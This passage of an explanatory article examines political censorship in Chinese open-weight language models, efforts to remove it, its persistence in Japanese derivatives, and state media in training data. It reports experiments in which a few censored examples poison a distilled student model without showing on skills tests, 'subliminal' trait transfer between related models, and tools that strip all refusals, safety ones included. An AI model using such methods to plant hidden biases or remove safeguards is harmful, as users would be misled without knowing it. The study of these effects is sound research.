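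Perplexity had missed the difference. One of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the unquantised version but served customers the quantised one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

China Media Project published its test on 4 March, before the fix, so quantisation may explain part of what it found. That explanation fits imperfectly, because the 8-bit copy that Rager and colleagues tested refused in English as well as Chinese, whereas China Media Project saw a clear improvement in English. Perplexity's training may have worked less well in Chinese. Perplexity published its own results for the full model, with 671 billion parameters and unrounded weights, but neither test establishes how that version behaves in Chinese.

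Quantisation is also a practical problem for people who want to run a model themselves, because they often use quantised copies when the originals need too much memory. Hugging Face lists a dozen quantised versions of the full R1 1776 alone. A civic group that chose R1 1776 for its lack of censorship would need to test the exact file it planned to use with its political questions.

Even the good result for the 16-bit copy is limited, because Rager and colleagues mainly looked for refusals and left subtler biases to future work.

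### What a list of topics leaves out

Perplexity's experts could list only the censored topics they knew about. Fine-tuning on 300 topics may well improve answers on others, since models tend to generalise from their training examples. But Perplexity's own test could easily miss topics where this didn't happen, because any topic the experts overlooked was probably missing from both the training examples and the test questions.

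Such behaviour can extend to subjects that someone listing what China censors would be unlikely to include. A June article by China Media Project (2025) describes asking R1-0528, DeepSeek's next version of R1, to explain Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University. The model gave a detailed answer in English, but its answer in Chinese was that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. It gave similar stock answers in Chinese about Boris Johnson's time in office and freedom of expression in India.

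R1-0528 also shows how quickly a repair can go out of date. SpeechMap, a non-profit project that tests which political questions AI models will answer, put 50 sensitive questions about China to successive DeepSeek models. These are the shares of questions they answered completely in Chinese:

| DeepSeek model | Release | Complete answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 52% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 30% |
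| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% |

The last figure represents a single question. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1, so the tightening was mainly in Chinese. China Media Project suspects that DeepSeek's success drew closer government attention, especially after dozens of local governments began adapting its models. That would explain the timing, but it is an inference.

The May release did not affect the January weights that Perplexity had altered, but users who wanted the newer version's abilities also got its stricter censorship unless someone repeated the fine-tuning. Because DeepSeek decides what each new version contains, people correcting its models can only respond after each release.

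### Modified versions of Qwen

Other companies have since taken up this work, mostly on Alibaba's Qwen models. In December 2025 Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses and edits AI models, released a version of Qwen3-Next that it said no longer refused political questions but kept ordinary safety limits. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) says the company edited the model without new training data. It published the code and questions it used to measure censorship, so outsiders can repeat the test. By July 2026 it had edited two more models in the same way. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) claims that the company found and removed the specific weights behind the restrictions, but both announcements are the seller's own descriptions of its products.

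Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, also fine-tuned a Chinese model, Qwen3.8-27B, to produce Arete-27B. Its stated aim was "to reinforce Western values", according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. On the lab's own test, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the same as for the Western models it tested. The lab used about 52.8 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of training text, an amount it called insignificant compared with Qwen's original training.

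According to a Russian-language account, *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, the test consisted of 803 prompts. Arete's score for factual accuracy rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, which is still mediocre. The gain is much less impressive than the fall in propaganda, so a model can stop repeating official phrases without becoming much more accurate about events.

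Nous concluded that the Chinese bias was a thin layer, applied late in training and easily removed. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing fine-tuning as a filter over a neutral core. Since all training adjusts the same weights, removing one set of habits means training in another, which can have side effects. The two views are partly compatible, because a habit can be easy to change even if nothing neutral lies beneath it. The 8-bit copies of R1 1776 suggest that a correction requiring little training may also be easy to undo. Nous's figures are not enough to tell whether Arete has this weakness.

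In October 2026 two more companies, Hirundo and Interpretic AI, announced modified Qwen models. Hirundo's research received more attention. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported on 2 October that Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. It also said that Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times and that its users included Airbnb and Uber. Hirundo planned to offer a "Westernized" version of Qwen.

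Hirundo has an obvious interest in such findings because it sells technology for removing bias from models. In 2025 it promoted a version of a distilled DeepSeek model from which it said it had removed racial, national and gender bias. *Hirundo Unlearns Bias from DeepSeek-R1 and Releases Debiased Model Publicly*, the announcement carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, warned businesses that biased models could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations, and presented Hirundo's "bias unlearning" technology as the answer. Hirundo's broad claim about Qwen is still believable, because other researchers have documented Chinese models repeating official positions. But no outside group appears to have replicated Hirundo's or Interpretic AI's political measurements, and the announcements of those results were only days old in early October, so it would be premature to rely on either company's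 figures for how much its modified model improves on the original.

Other tools remove refusals indiscriminately. This can remove a model's reluctance to help with dangerous requests along with its political refusals, without correcting false or slanted answers.

### Who chooses the replacement answers

Some users objected to R1 1776 on principle. On the model's page, lzh7522 argued in *Ethical issue(s)* that Perplexity had collected data only on topics censored in China and had therefore produced "another BIASED model". In *severe ethical red flags*, alan12321 accused the company of adding unverified anti-China narratives and asked it to open its data to an outside audit. A reply pointed out that alan12321's complaint gave no example of such a narrative.

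The charge of bias is weak where the new answer supplies a fact. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and an answer that includes this is better than a refusal, whatever the motives of the model's maker. The charge is stronger where people disagree about values or about which facts matter. An answer about Taiwan's status has to describe it somehow, and there may be no wording that everyone in Taipei, Beijing and Washington would call neutral. Training only on topics about China could also make a model's answers more candid about the Chinese government's abuses but not about any other government's.

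The request for an audit was reasonable even though the accusation came without evidence. Unless outsiders know where Perplexity got its replacement answers, they cannot easily tell whether an odd claim came from a historian, a newspaper or another AI model. If the answers came from another model, R1 1776 may have picked up that model's tendencies too.

Western models also refuse some political requests. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six companies, five of them American. It asked them to criticize the authorities in five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. The researchers ran the tests from Australia, where those restrictive laws do not apply. The Board's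 *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* says that such answers reinforce those laws whether or not the developers intended it. Replacing a Chinese model's answers with an American model's could therefore still leave out some of the same criticism.

Nous ran into a related problem when choosing a model to help retrain Qwen. It evidently could not judge a model's values by the developer's nationality alone. It first considered Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia, but decided that Chinese values had already influenced that model too heavily. It instead used Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

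Nous was at least open about making a political choice. Its 803 prompts covered freedom of speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. Few people would object to correcting a false account of Tiananmen Square, but citizens of democracies vote on whether to favour free markets. A trade union studying its city's housing contracts might not want a model that a company had trained to favour free markets. The lab wrote that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away", which applies to Arete as much as to Qwen.

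Fine-tuning therefore does not make the model neutral, because it moves the choice of values from the original developer to whoever does the fine-tuning. Defenders of open weights can fairly answer that it gives people more choice. With a closed model, the provider alone decides the answers. With R1, people who disliked DeepSeek's answers could use Perplexity's version, and people who disliked both could make their own if they had the skill and the computers.

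The value of this choice depends on who makes the alternatives and how much they publish. Several groups have shown that such alternatives can be made, but the versions described here all come from companies. They all correct Chinese models for customers who want fewer of the Chinese government's positions. This helps a reader who wants to know about Xinjiang, but offers less to someone in Nairobi who wants neither Beijing's view of the world nor Silicon Valley's.

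The published material is also incomplete. Multiverse's test questions let others check whether its edits did what the company claimed. To judge the values that replaced the old ones, people would also need the list of topics, the training answers and the sources for those answers. A civic group making its own version could publish all of this, and its members could debate the answers before training a model on them.

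## What Japanese models built on Qwen kept from it

Perplexity and Nous retrained Chinese models to change their political answers. Most companies that build on another developer's weights have more ordinary goals, such as better Japanese, and may never check what the model writes about Taiwan. If the effects of the original developer's political training remain after this kind of work, they can shape the answers given to people who have never heard of the original model.

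Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, looked for such traces in Japan. By the end of July 2025, they had found 19 open-weight models that six Japanese companies had built on Chinese ones, mostly on Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen appealed to these companies because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use. The companies typically continued pretraining Qwen on Japanese text, such as Wikipedia and Aozora Bunko, an online library of Japanese literature. Many then fine-tuned the result but rarely disclosed how.

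### Three hundred questions from a Chinese test

The questions came from a set of 2,100 that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in August 2024 to help companies test their models against China's rules on AI output. Ito and Takaguchi used the 300 about overthrowing the government, damaging China's security or image, and splitting the country. They asked 25 models these questions in simplified Chinese and cut off each reply at 100 tokens.

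They then searched the 7,500 replies for set phrases. A reply containing "sorry" or "cannot answer" counted as a refusal, and one containing a phrase like "as an AI language model" counted as a reservation. The table shows how often each group's replies contained either kind of phrase.

| Models | Number tested | Average rate | Questions out of 300 | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
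| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | about 122 | 0% and 67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | about 35 | 0% and 35.7% |
| Meta's Llama | 4 | 5.8% | about 17 | 0% and 21.3% |

The Chinese models average 34.9 points above Llama, and the derivatives average 5.9 points above it. By this measure, the derivatives kept about 17% of the gap between Chinese and Western models.

That percentage depends heavily on which models represent each side. Llama 2 13B produced 64 of the 69 refusals in the Llama group. Without it, the Western average drops to 0.6% and the derivatives' share of the gap rises to about 28%. The Chinese average is also a questionable baseline because it includes Baichuan's models, which rarely refused, while all four derivatives were built on Qwen. The nine Qwen models averaged 54%, and the derivatives kept only about 12% of the gap when compared with them.

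The four derivatives also differed greatly from one another. Two never gave a refusal or reservation, one did so for 11% of the questions, and one, which the study calls model D, did so for 35.7%. Two of the original Qwen models had lower rates than model D. A Japanese business choosing among the four could have picked a model that gave no refusals or reservations in the test, or one that gave more than a hundred.

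Ito and Takaguchi could not explain the difference, since all four models had gone through continued pretraining on Japanese text. One possible explanation is that the companies started from different versions of Qwen. In the study's list of Japanese models, one from Abeja began with an "Instruct" version, which Alibaba had already post-trained to follow instructions. The earliest model listed, from rinna, began with plain Qwen-7B. Starting from a version without post-training would avoid any refusals that Alibaba added at that stage.

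Nobody can check this from the published results, because the study does not name the four derivatives or compare each with its base model. Model D's 35.7% could be roughly half its base model's score or slightly above it, since the Qwen models ranged from 29.7% to 67%. The two derivatives that scored zero had probably lost most of the refusals, because every Qwen model tested scored well above zero. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual replies and found much less Chinese political content in these two.

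Reading the answers mattered because the word lists could miss slanted ones. One question asked how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. Model D replied that the independence movement was "illegal, violent and destructive". Another derivative, asked about supporting separatist activity in Taiwan, cited China's constitution and called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Neither reply, as translated, contains any of the listed phrases, so the count probably left out some of the study's most striking evidence. The 100-token limit may have cut off more, since a model can start with background and make its political point later.

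The count may also include refusals that have nothing to do with Chinese politics. A cautious model from any country might decline to help someone spread false information, and Llama 2 13B refused to help distort history to attack the Communist Party. R1dacted had removed such questions from its set. Official phrases about Taiwan in a Japanese company's model are harder to explain as ordinary caution.

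Japanese customers will also mostly write in Japanese. R1 censored the same questions at very different rates in Chinese, Korean and Farsi, so the Chinese-language results do not show what these customers would see.

There is a before-and-after comparison for a later Japanese model, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI adapted from DeepSeek V3.1 for its chatbot. Lautier reports in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that the model refused 72% of certain politically sensitive questions before Sakana's post-training and almost none afterwards. These are apparently the company's own figures, and Sakana was trying to correct the model's bias, so they do not show the effect of Japanese text alone.

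### Models whose origin is hard to see

Someone who knows that a model was built on Qwen can test it on the subjects Qwen tends to avoid, but some developers don't make this origin easy to find.

On 17 March 2026 the e-commerce company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a Japanese government programme to strengthen the country's AI development, paid for part of the training. Rakuten credited "the best from the open-source community" but named no model. Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) gave Japanese readers much the same description.

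People discovered the origin of Rakuten's model because they could open its files. According to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, relaying a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, Japanese users found a reference to DeepSeek V3 in the model's configuration file. Rakuten added a DeepSeek copyright notice after they complained. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* also identifies DeepSeek V3 as the base.

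Rakuten's own descriptions do not confirm that its model was built on DeepSeek V3, but the page that accompanies the weights gives its size as 671 billion parameters, exactly the size of DeepSeek V3 (Rakuten, 2026). Together with the reported file and notice, that leaves little doubt. DeepSeek's licence allows commercial reuse, so Rakuten was free to build on the model. Critics objected that a publicly funded company had promoted a Japanese model without mentioning what it was built on.

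The model's answers had first made the users suspicious. When it explained Japan's position on the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, it also set out China's claim. In answering about Japan's war in China, it listed atrocities such as those of Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit. These answers are poor evidence of Chinese origin and no evidence of censorship, because a good model from any country might mention China's claim and Unit 731's crimes, which historians have documented. The reports do not measure whether Rakuten's model kept DeepSeek's political refusals.

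A model's answer about who made it is also unreliable. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed the descriptions several models had been trained to give of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then produced answers identifying it as Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's answers named OpenAI as its creator.

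Companies can also disclose a model's origin in one place and obscure it in another. Abeja includes "Qwen" in the name of its Qwen-based model. But Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), on its page about GENIAC, quotes an Abeja representative on the company's "proprietary development" of Japanese language models in earlier rounds of the programme. Ito and Takaguchi found that projects run by the ministry and a national research agency had registered some Qwen derivatives as "domestic base models". They urged caution with that label, which is sensible because an official might reasonably assume from it that a Japanese company controlled the model's training from the beginning.

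Singapore's national AI programme is more open about its sources. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (November 2025) reported that the programme had moved its Sea-Lion models from Meta's models to Qwen. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* confirms that version 4 used Qwen3-32B. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* names the Qwen model it started from and the larger Qwen model used as its teacher.

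This disclosure mainly helps people who download the weights. The page's worked example is an assistant that searches for flats in Tampines, a Singapore suburb, and someone using it to find a home has little reason to look up the model behind it. Developers who read the page will find tests of translation, summarising, cultural knowledge and other skills, but none of political refusals.

### Continued training and distillation

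The four Japanese models in Ito and Takaguchi's test started with Qwen's weights. Continued training on Japanese literature changes those weights, but the literature contains few examples of how to answer a question about Taiwan. The new training can therefore leave Qwen's political tendencies in place.

In distillation, the student model may start from weights unrelated to its teacher's. What it learns about politics then depends mainly on whether the training examples include the teacher's political answers. Some models combine distillation with inherited weights. Sea-Lion version 4.5, for example, started with Qwen's weights and learned from a larger Qwen model's outputs.

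Naseh and colleagues found that the six small models DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored almost nothing. To test whether distillation can pass on censorship, they added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 distillation examples that developers had used to teach reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture and tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

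With 30 censored examples, about 3% of the mixture, the student gave censored answers to 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). With ten, it did so for 82%. When the researchers replaced the ten official-sounding answers with the same refusal sentence, the rate rose to 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to memorise.

The student's other abilities declined only slightly. It scored 84.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems when trained without the censored examples and 81.2% with 30 of them, still above the 77% it had scored before any distillation. An ordinary skills test would probably not have revealed the censorship. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, and the student sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

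The experiment does not contradict the results for DeepSeek's own distilled models, because the training data differed. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, and censored political answers may have been rare among them. The few refusals mostly concerned Tiananmen Square, so the researchers suggested that some censored examples had slipped into the data.

In July 2026 CTGT, an AI lab in San Francisco, reported another test of distillation in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, which its founder wrote under the name cgorlla. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It then gave both models 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned a sensitive Chinese subject and the other a comparable one elsewhere. For example, it paired the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet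 Ukraine. These pairs separate reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss terrible events.

Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (r = 0.948). On the core political pairs, the teacher's answers about Chinese and non-Chinese subjects scored about 45 points apart. Each distilled student's gap was within one point of the gap in the model it started from.

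The finance training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects, which one commenter called "a very big disclaimer". A student model trained only on option pricing has no chance to copy its teacher's answers on Tiananmen Square. A defender of the experiment replied that CTGT did this deliberately to test whether censorship could pass through unrelated material. The reply is fair, but it makes the result much narrower than the post's title. CTGT's result is compatible with the finding by Naseh and colleagues that a student copies censorship when its training data includes it.

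Semafor reported that CTGT's findings undercut American officials' fear that open Chinese models spread Chinese political ideas. That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which covered only one teacher model and one student model. The same report mentions that Cursor, which makes coding software, built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi. CTGT did not test models that, like Cursor's, start from a Chinese model's weights. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models to financial firms, although Semafor notes that those do not use Chinese models.

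### Hidden transfer between related models

The idea that a trait could pass from one model to another through unrelated training data comes from research on "subliminal learning" by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also tended to prefer owls, even when the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait. In the main experiments, the effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model.

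A simplified mathematical case explains why the base matters. Suppose teacher and student begin as identical copies, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any given text, a matrix J describes how small changes in the weights alter the model's output, so the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether that is towards the teacher, multiply the two directions together:

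Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs on the text differ at all, even if the text has nothing to do with owls. The argument fails if the two models began with different weights, because their outputs would then differ for many other reasons. It also covers only one small step, so it cannot be used to predict how strongly a full course of training will pass on a trait.

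This theory predicts CTGT's result, as CTGT's founder acknowledged, because GPT-OSS and DeepSeek have separate origins. He planned to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen next. Shared nationality may matter less than that plan suggests, because DeepSeek V4 and a Qwen model that Alibaba trained from scratch don't share starting weights either. A closer test would censor one of two copies of the same Qwen model and have it teach the other arithmetic.

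One follow-up conflicts with a strict rule that hidden transfer needs a shared base model. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes fine-tuning OLMo-3-32B, a fully open American model, on answers from other companies' models. When asked "who do you work for lol", it named OpenAI in seven of eight replies after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic in seven of eight after training on answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Neither teacher belongs to the OLMo family. Training on answers from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

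OLMo may already have associated the teachers' style with the companies that made them. Its pretraining text probably included many chatbot conversations from the internet, from which it could have learned how ChatGPT or Claude tends to write and which company makes each one. Learning to imitate that style might then have led it to give the company's name, even without shared weights. This is a conjecture, and a company name is much simpler to pass on than a pattern of political refusals. But the possibility means it isn't safe to assume that CTGT's result holds for every pair of unrelated models.

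Distillation is also harder to detect than continued training. Rakuten's users could find DeepSeek named in a configuration file because the company had reportedly built on DeepSeek's weights. If Rakuten had instead trained its own weights on DeepSeek's answers, it would have had no reason to name DeepSeek in that file, and users would have needed the training data, or an honest account of it, to discover the connection.

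## State media in the training data of open and closed models

R1's refusals and R1 1776's replacement answers came from choices that companies made in training. Governments can also influence models through the text that developers collect. If a government scripts its newspapers and deletes criticism from the web, a developer that gathers text from that country's internet will collect more of the government's account and less criticism of it, whatever the developer's politics.

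*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, traces this route in six studies. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The researchers call news that a state scripts or curates "state-coordinated media". They avoid "propaganda" because people often use that word just to attack media they oppose.

### Scripted news in a public collection

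The team began with CulturaX, a training dataset that anyone can examine. It contains 6.3 trillion tokens of text in 167 languages. The text comes from Common Crawl, an archive used by many developers that holds more than 250 billion automatically gathered web pages.

The researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, with two sets of state-coordinated news. The first set held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Both commercial and party newspapers had printed these scripts. The second set held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

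To find copied passages, they counted every run of five consecutive words in each document. If **a** and **b** are the lists of counts for two documents, their similarity is

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The similarity score is 0 when two documents share no five-word run and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions. The team set a low threshold of 0.2 for a match because a web page usually contains menus, advertisements and other articles besides the copied passage. Two assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other put the figure at 94.8%.

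About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Documents about football or the weather matched at around that rate. Among documents that named political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. These higher rates matter more than the average because a model learns how people write about a party congress mainly from pages that mention one.

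Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison undercounts Wikipedia text, because the team identified Wikipedia pages only by web address but identified state news wherever someone had copied it. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. That is still a large imbalance, since the two sets of source texts were similar in size.

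### Why blocking official websites would remove little

A developer who excluded government and news sites would remove little of this material. The researchers identified government pages by their addresses and news sites from a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites. Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from these sites, which also supplied 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. Blocking them would therefore remove a lot of other text, and the share of matching documents in what remained would fall only from 1.64% to about 1.56%.

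The rest of the matches came from all over the Chinese web. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The top site, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied 4,059 of the 3.1 million matches. The list of official sites is probably incomplete, so their true share may be higher than 12.2%, but only a very different list would change the conclusion.

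Official wording spreads because newspapers must print some scripts, other sites copy the newspapers, and officials and ordinary writers adopt phrases that the state has standardised. Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with the official text. Like the researchers, a developer could search for those passages instead of blocking sites, but would first need a large collection of the state's scripts. Such a filter might also remove a critic's article that quoted an official speech at length.

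### Signs of the same text in closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for phrases that the companies' models had memorised. They chose 1,000 sequences of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated news and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each sequence and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending.

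The five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases. They completed these at least as often as the ordinary web phrases, which included disclaimers widely repeated on Chinese sites. The researchers chose repetitive phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, so the percentages don't measure how much state media the models learned from. The completions are good evidence that the models encountered the wording in training, though perhaps on a site outside state media, such as a machinery company's.

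### Adding scripted news to Llama

Finding text in a collection does not establish that it changes a model's answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues needed a model whose weights they could alter, and they chose Meta's Llama 2 13B. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. They made three versions by continuing its pretraining on different Chinese texts:

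- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length;
- random Chinese documents from CulturaX, after removing those that resembled state-coordinated news.

The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned every copy, along with the original model, on the same English instructions and answers so that each could answer questions. They asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the altered model's answer or the original's was more favourable to China.

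After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the altered model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of Chinese text made favourable answers more common, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The comparison with the second version is important because it separates the effect of government scripts from that of ordinary state-controlled reporting on similar subjects.

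Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, as did the version trained on random documents. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not and called China a democratic country. The version trained on unscripted state news also answered that it is not, but described a hybrid system. Single answers can be misleading. Asked about local elections, the version trained on random documents wrongly described a multi-party system, while the one trained on unscripted state news mentioned unfair rules. The 80% figure is more informative, although it measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much.

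The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but they also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. A Japanese company that avoids Qwen because of Alibaba's political training could therefore still get some of this influence from Chinese text in another model's pretraining data.

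The experiment exaggerates some features of ordinary training. Text that a model sees last tends to affect it most, and here the scripted news came after nearly everything else. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same researchers, advises caution in reading the result for this reason. The effect of the scripted news also weakened when the team translated the instruction examples used in post-training into Chinese. Careful post-training in every language might reduce the influence considerably, though the experiment did not test how far this could go.

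Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on much less Chinese text than Qwen or DeepSeek, so a few thousand articles would be a far smaller addition to those models' training data. The experiment led to the same main conclusions when repeated on Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat newer model, but this part of the evidence still depends on two fairly small models from one company.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

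If Chinese state media influences a model mainly through Chinese text, questions in Chinese should produce more favourable answers than the same questions in English. The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5, translating its answers so that the nine assistants who compared them could not tell which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer originally written in Chinese as the more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

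The team then tested four models on a larger set of questions, with AI models as judges. These are the results for questions about China:

| Model | Share of comparisons in which the Chinese answer was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

An AI judge could share the bias it is supposed to measure, so the researchers corrected for this with a sample of human judgements. The results hardly changed. The pattern also appeared with real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

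The larger model in each family showed the bigger difference, so more capable models are not necessarily safer in this respect. Several models' favourable tone in Chinese extended to Russia and North Korea, but results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

Chinese-language text could be more favorable to China for reasons other than state control. People often write more warmly about their own country, and many of a government's harshest critics write in English for a foreign audience. The Llama experiment helps separate these effects from that of state media, because training on scripted news shifted the model's answers more than training on other Chinese text did. But it cannot show how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude came from state media.

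### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, the team looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Polish text comes mostly from Poland, for example, so Polish media should strongly influence what a model learns in Polish. Spanish would not suit this test because a model learns it from the media of many countries.

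The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions about each country, once in English and once in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government and its institutions in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language.

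The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same languages, to check whether models are simply more positive in some languages, perhaps because they write them less well. The link with press freedom generally disappeared, which suggests that it has to do with how each country's media cover their own country. Models were still somewhat more positive about China in the languages of less free countries, so the test does not fully rule out an effect of language alone.

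Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational, since countries with controlled media also differ from free ones in wealth, internet use and much else. They acknowledge that each of their six studies could be explained by something else, but argue that state control of the media explains all six together better than any rival explanation. That seems right for China, where they found state media text in training data, altered a model by training it on that text, and observed the expected pattern in other models. For Turkmenistan and Vietnam, they have only the pattern in models' answers.

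### Newer models

All the closed models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the memorisation, language and country studies on current models, including some from DeepSeek and xAI, the developer of Grok. Good Authority reports that the findings held. When GPT-5.5 was tested across 38 countries, its answers in the national language were still more favourable to those in power in countries with less open media.

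The newer models also completed state-media phrases at much higher rates than the older ones. Of the nine current models the team compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. An ordinary user might ask a question in two languages and look for differences, but this check will find nothing wrong if the model's answers follow the official line in both.

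### Text that censors removed

Scripted news adds official views to the training data, and censorship removes competing ones. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on text shaped by deletion, alteration and self-censorship. Such a model may be less likely to express the views that censors suppress, even if its developer never asked it to avoid them.

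They tested for this by comparing the two ways of writing Chinese. People in mainland China mostly use simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. Computers store the two sets as different symbols, so a model can associate different content with each. A sentence has the same meaning and grammar in both scripts, so this comparison avoids most of the translation problems of comparing Chinese with English.

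The researchers wrote prompts that began "Tell me about" and ended with a subject. They used 1,147 sensitive subjects, such as banned keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. They gave every prompt to seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, ten times in each script.

ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region, differed between simplified and traditional Chinese characters. In simplified characters, it described the Uyghurs' language, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese people. In traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. Someone who read only the first answer would find no false statements in it and might never learn that it left anything out.

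The overall results were less clear-cut. The paper compared how often models refused, how opinionated their answers were, how closely the answers resembled censored text, and which words the models associated with each subject. On prompts in Chinese, 17 of the 28 combinations of model and measure gave what the paper counts as evidence of censorship bias. But it counted any significant difference in refusals, in either direction, and most models refused more often in traditional characters. For the two Claude models, answers in traditional characters also looked more like censored text, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

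The evidence that censorship affected Meta's Llama 3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, is particularly weak. On prompts in Chinese, the model showed evidence on just one measure, resemblance to censored text. It also showed a significant difference on that measure for ordinary nouns, so something other than censorship, such as the amount of training text in each script, may explain the result. Across all the models, there was more evidence for sensitive subjects than for ordinary nouns, so Ahmed and colleagues have a reasonable case for the general effect. They accept that they cannot firmly establish the cause without the training data.

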